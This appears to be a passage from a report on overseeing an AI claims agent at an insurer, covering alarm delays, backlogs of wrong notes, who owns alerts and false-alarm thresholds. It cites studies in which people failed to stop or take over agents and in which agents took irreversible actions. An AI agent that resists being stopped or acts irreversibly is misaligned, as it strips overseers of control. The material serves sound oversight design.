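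A working switch may not be enough to give people control of an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 failures in the interaction between people and agents. In 42 of them, people recognised a problem but tried and failed to stop the agent or take over. In 152, nobody noticed the error before it had an effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how well people detect and correct a problem, how long they take and whether the system recovers, because an approval button alone is weak evidence that people can correct problems.

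### The notes already used

Stopping an agent doesn't correct its earlier work, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may be useless against irreversible actions. The number of wrong notes already in use depends mainly on how quickly the alarm came. The chart for water damage takes about 4 days to raise an alarm, and the chart for all notes takes about 12. At 20 extra wrong notes a day, those delays leave backlogs of about 80 and 240 notes.

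| | Alarm after 4 days | Alarm after 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| All notes since the change | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Water-damage notes | 400 | 1,200 |
| Wrong because of the new limit | 80 | 240 |
| Hours to correct them if a program can find them | 13 | 40 |
| Hours if staff must read every water-damage note | 67 | 200 |

The hours again assume ten minutes a note. A program can find the wrong notes by selecting water-damage claims reported since 1 June, 31 to 60 days after discovery. This works only if the insurer stores the report date and the discovery date as separate fields, which is one more reason to include them in the specification. The backlog grows by 20 notes each day between the alarm and the restriction, so a team that takes three days to act on the faster alarm has 140 notes to correct.

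Correcting the notes may not be enough, because their contents may already have been copied elsewhere. For about five months, two jobs in Wu's system saved notes that contained only a stray command option. By the time anyone noticed, 327 of these notes had entered the search index, the weekly review and the nightly digest. At the insurer, a wrong verdict might already be in a letter to the policyholder or a monthly report, or the agent might fetch it with the customer's history when they make another claim.

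The insurer should begin with claims it hasn't yet paid and tell the handlers working on them. For late claims it has already paid, the head of claims policy and the lawyers have to decide whether the payments stand. If the error had gone the other way, the insurer would have refused valid claims, so policyholders would need to hear sooner.

After somebody corrects the rules page, the experts should read new notes before the agent fills in the verdict again, because a repair can pass its tests without fixing the problem. In Wu's system, a nightly digest took nearly all its citations from a single month. The first repair passed all 22 of its tests but only moved the problem to the other end of the archive. The tests checked the mechanism but not which months the reader would see.

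If the new notes are right, the insurer resets the chart to zero and adds the case to the reference set. It can then replay the incident whenever someone changes the agent or the monitor.

### Who owns the alarm

An alarm needs one named recipient who is allowed to act on it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 42% of the engineers and IT staff in Splunk's survey said their main difficulty in monitoring AI was that another team was responsible for it. At the insurer, the recipient could be the senior handler who maintains the reference set. That person can recognise a wrong note, and needs permission to halt automatic payments without asking first. The engineer who traces the cause can join later, as can the head of claims policy, who decides about past payments.

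Too many false alarms can make even a good owner ineffective. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They add that judging an agent's work takes knowledge of the subject as well as skill in sorting alerts, so a company can't easily hire more people to do it.

The insurer can limit the problem when it sets the thresholds of its ten charts. With a threshold of 4.6 instead of 6.9, the chart for water damage would detect the rule change about a day sooner, which would prevent 20 to 30 wrong notes. But the ten charts together could then raise about 36 false alarms a year instead of about four. At four hours each, the extra investigations would take the senior handler nearly 130 hours a year.
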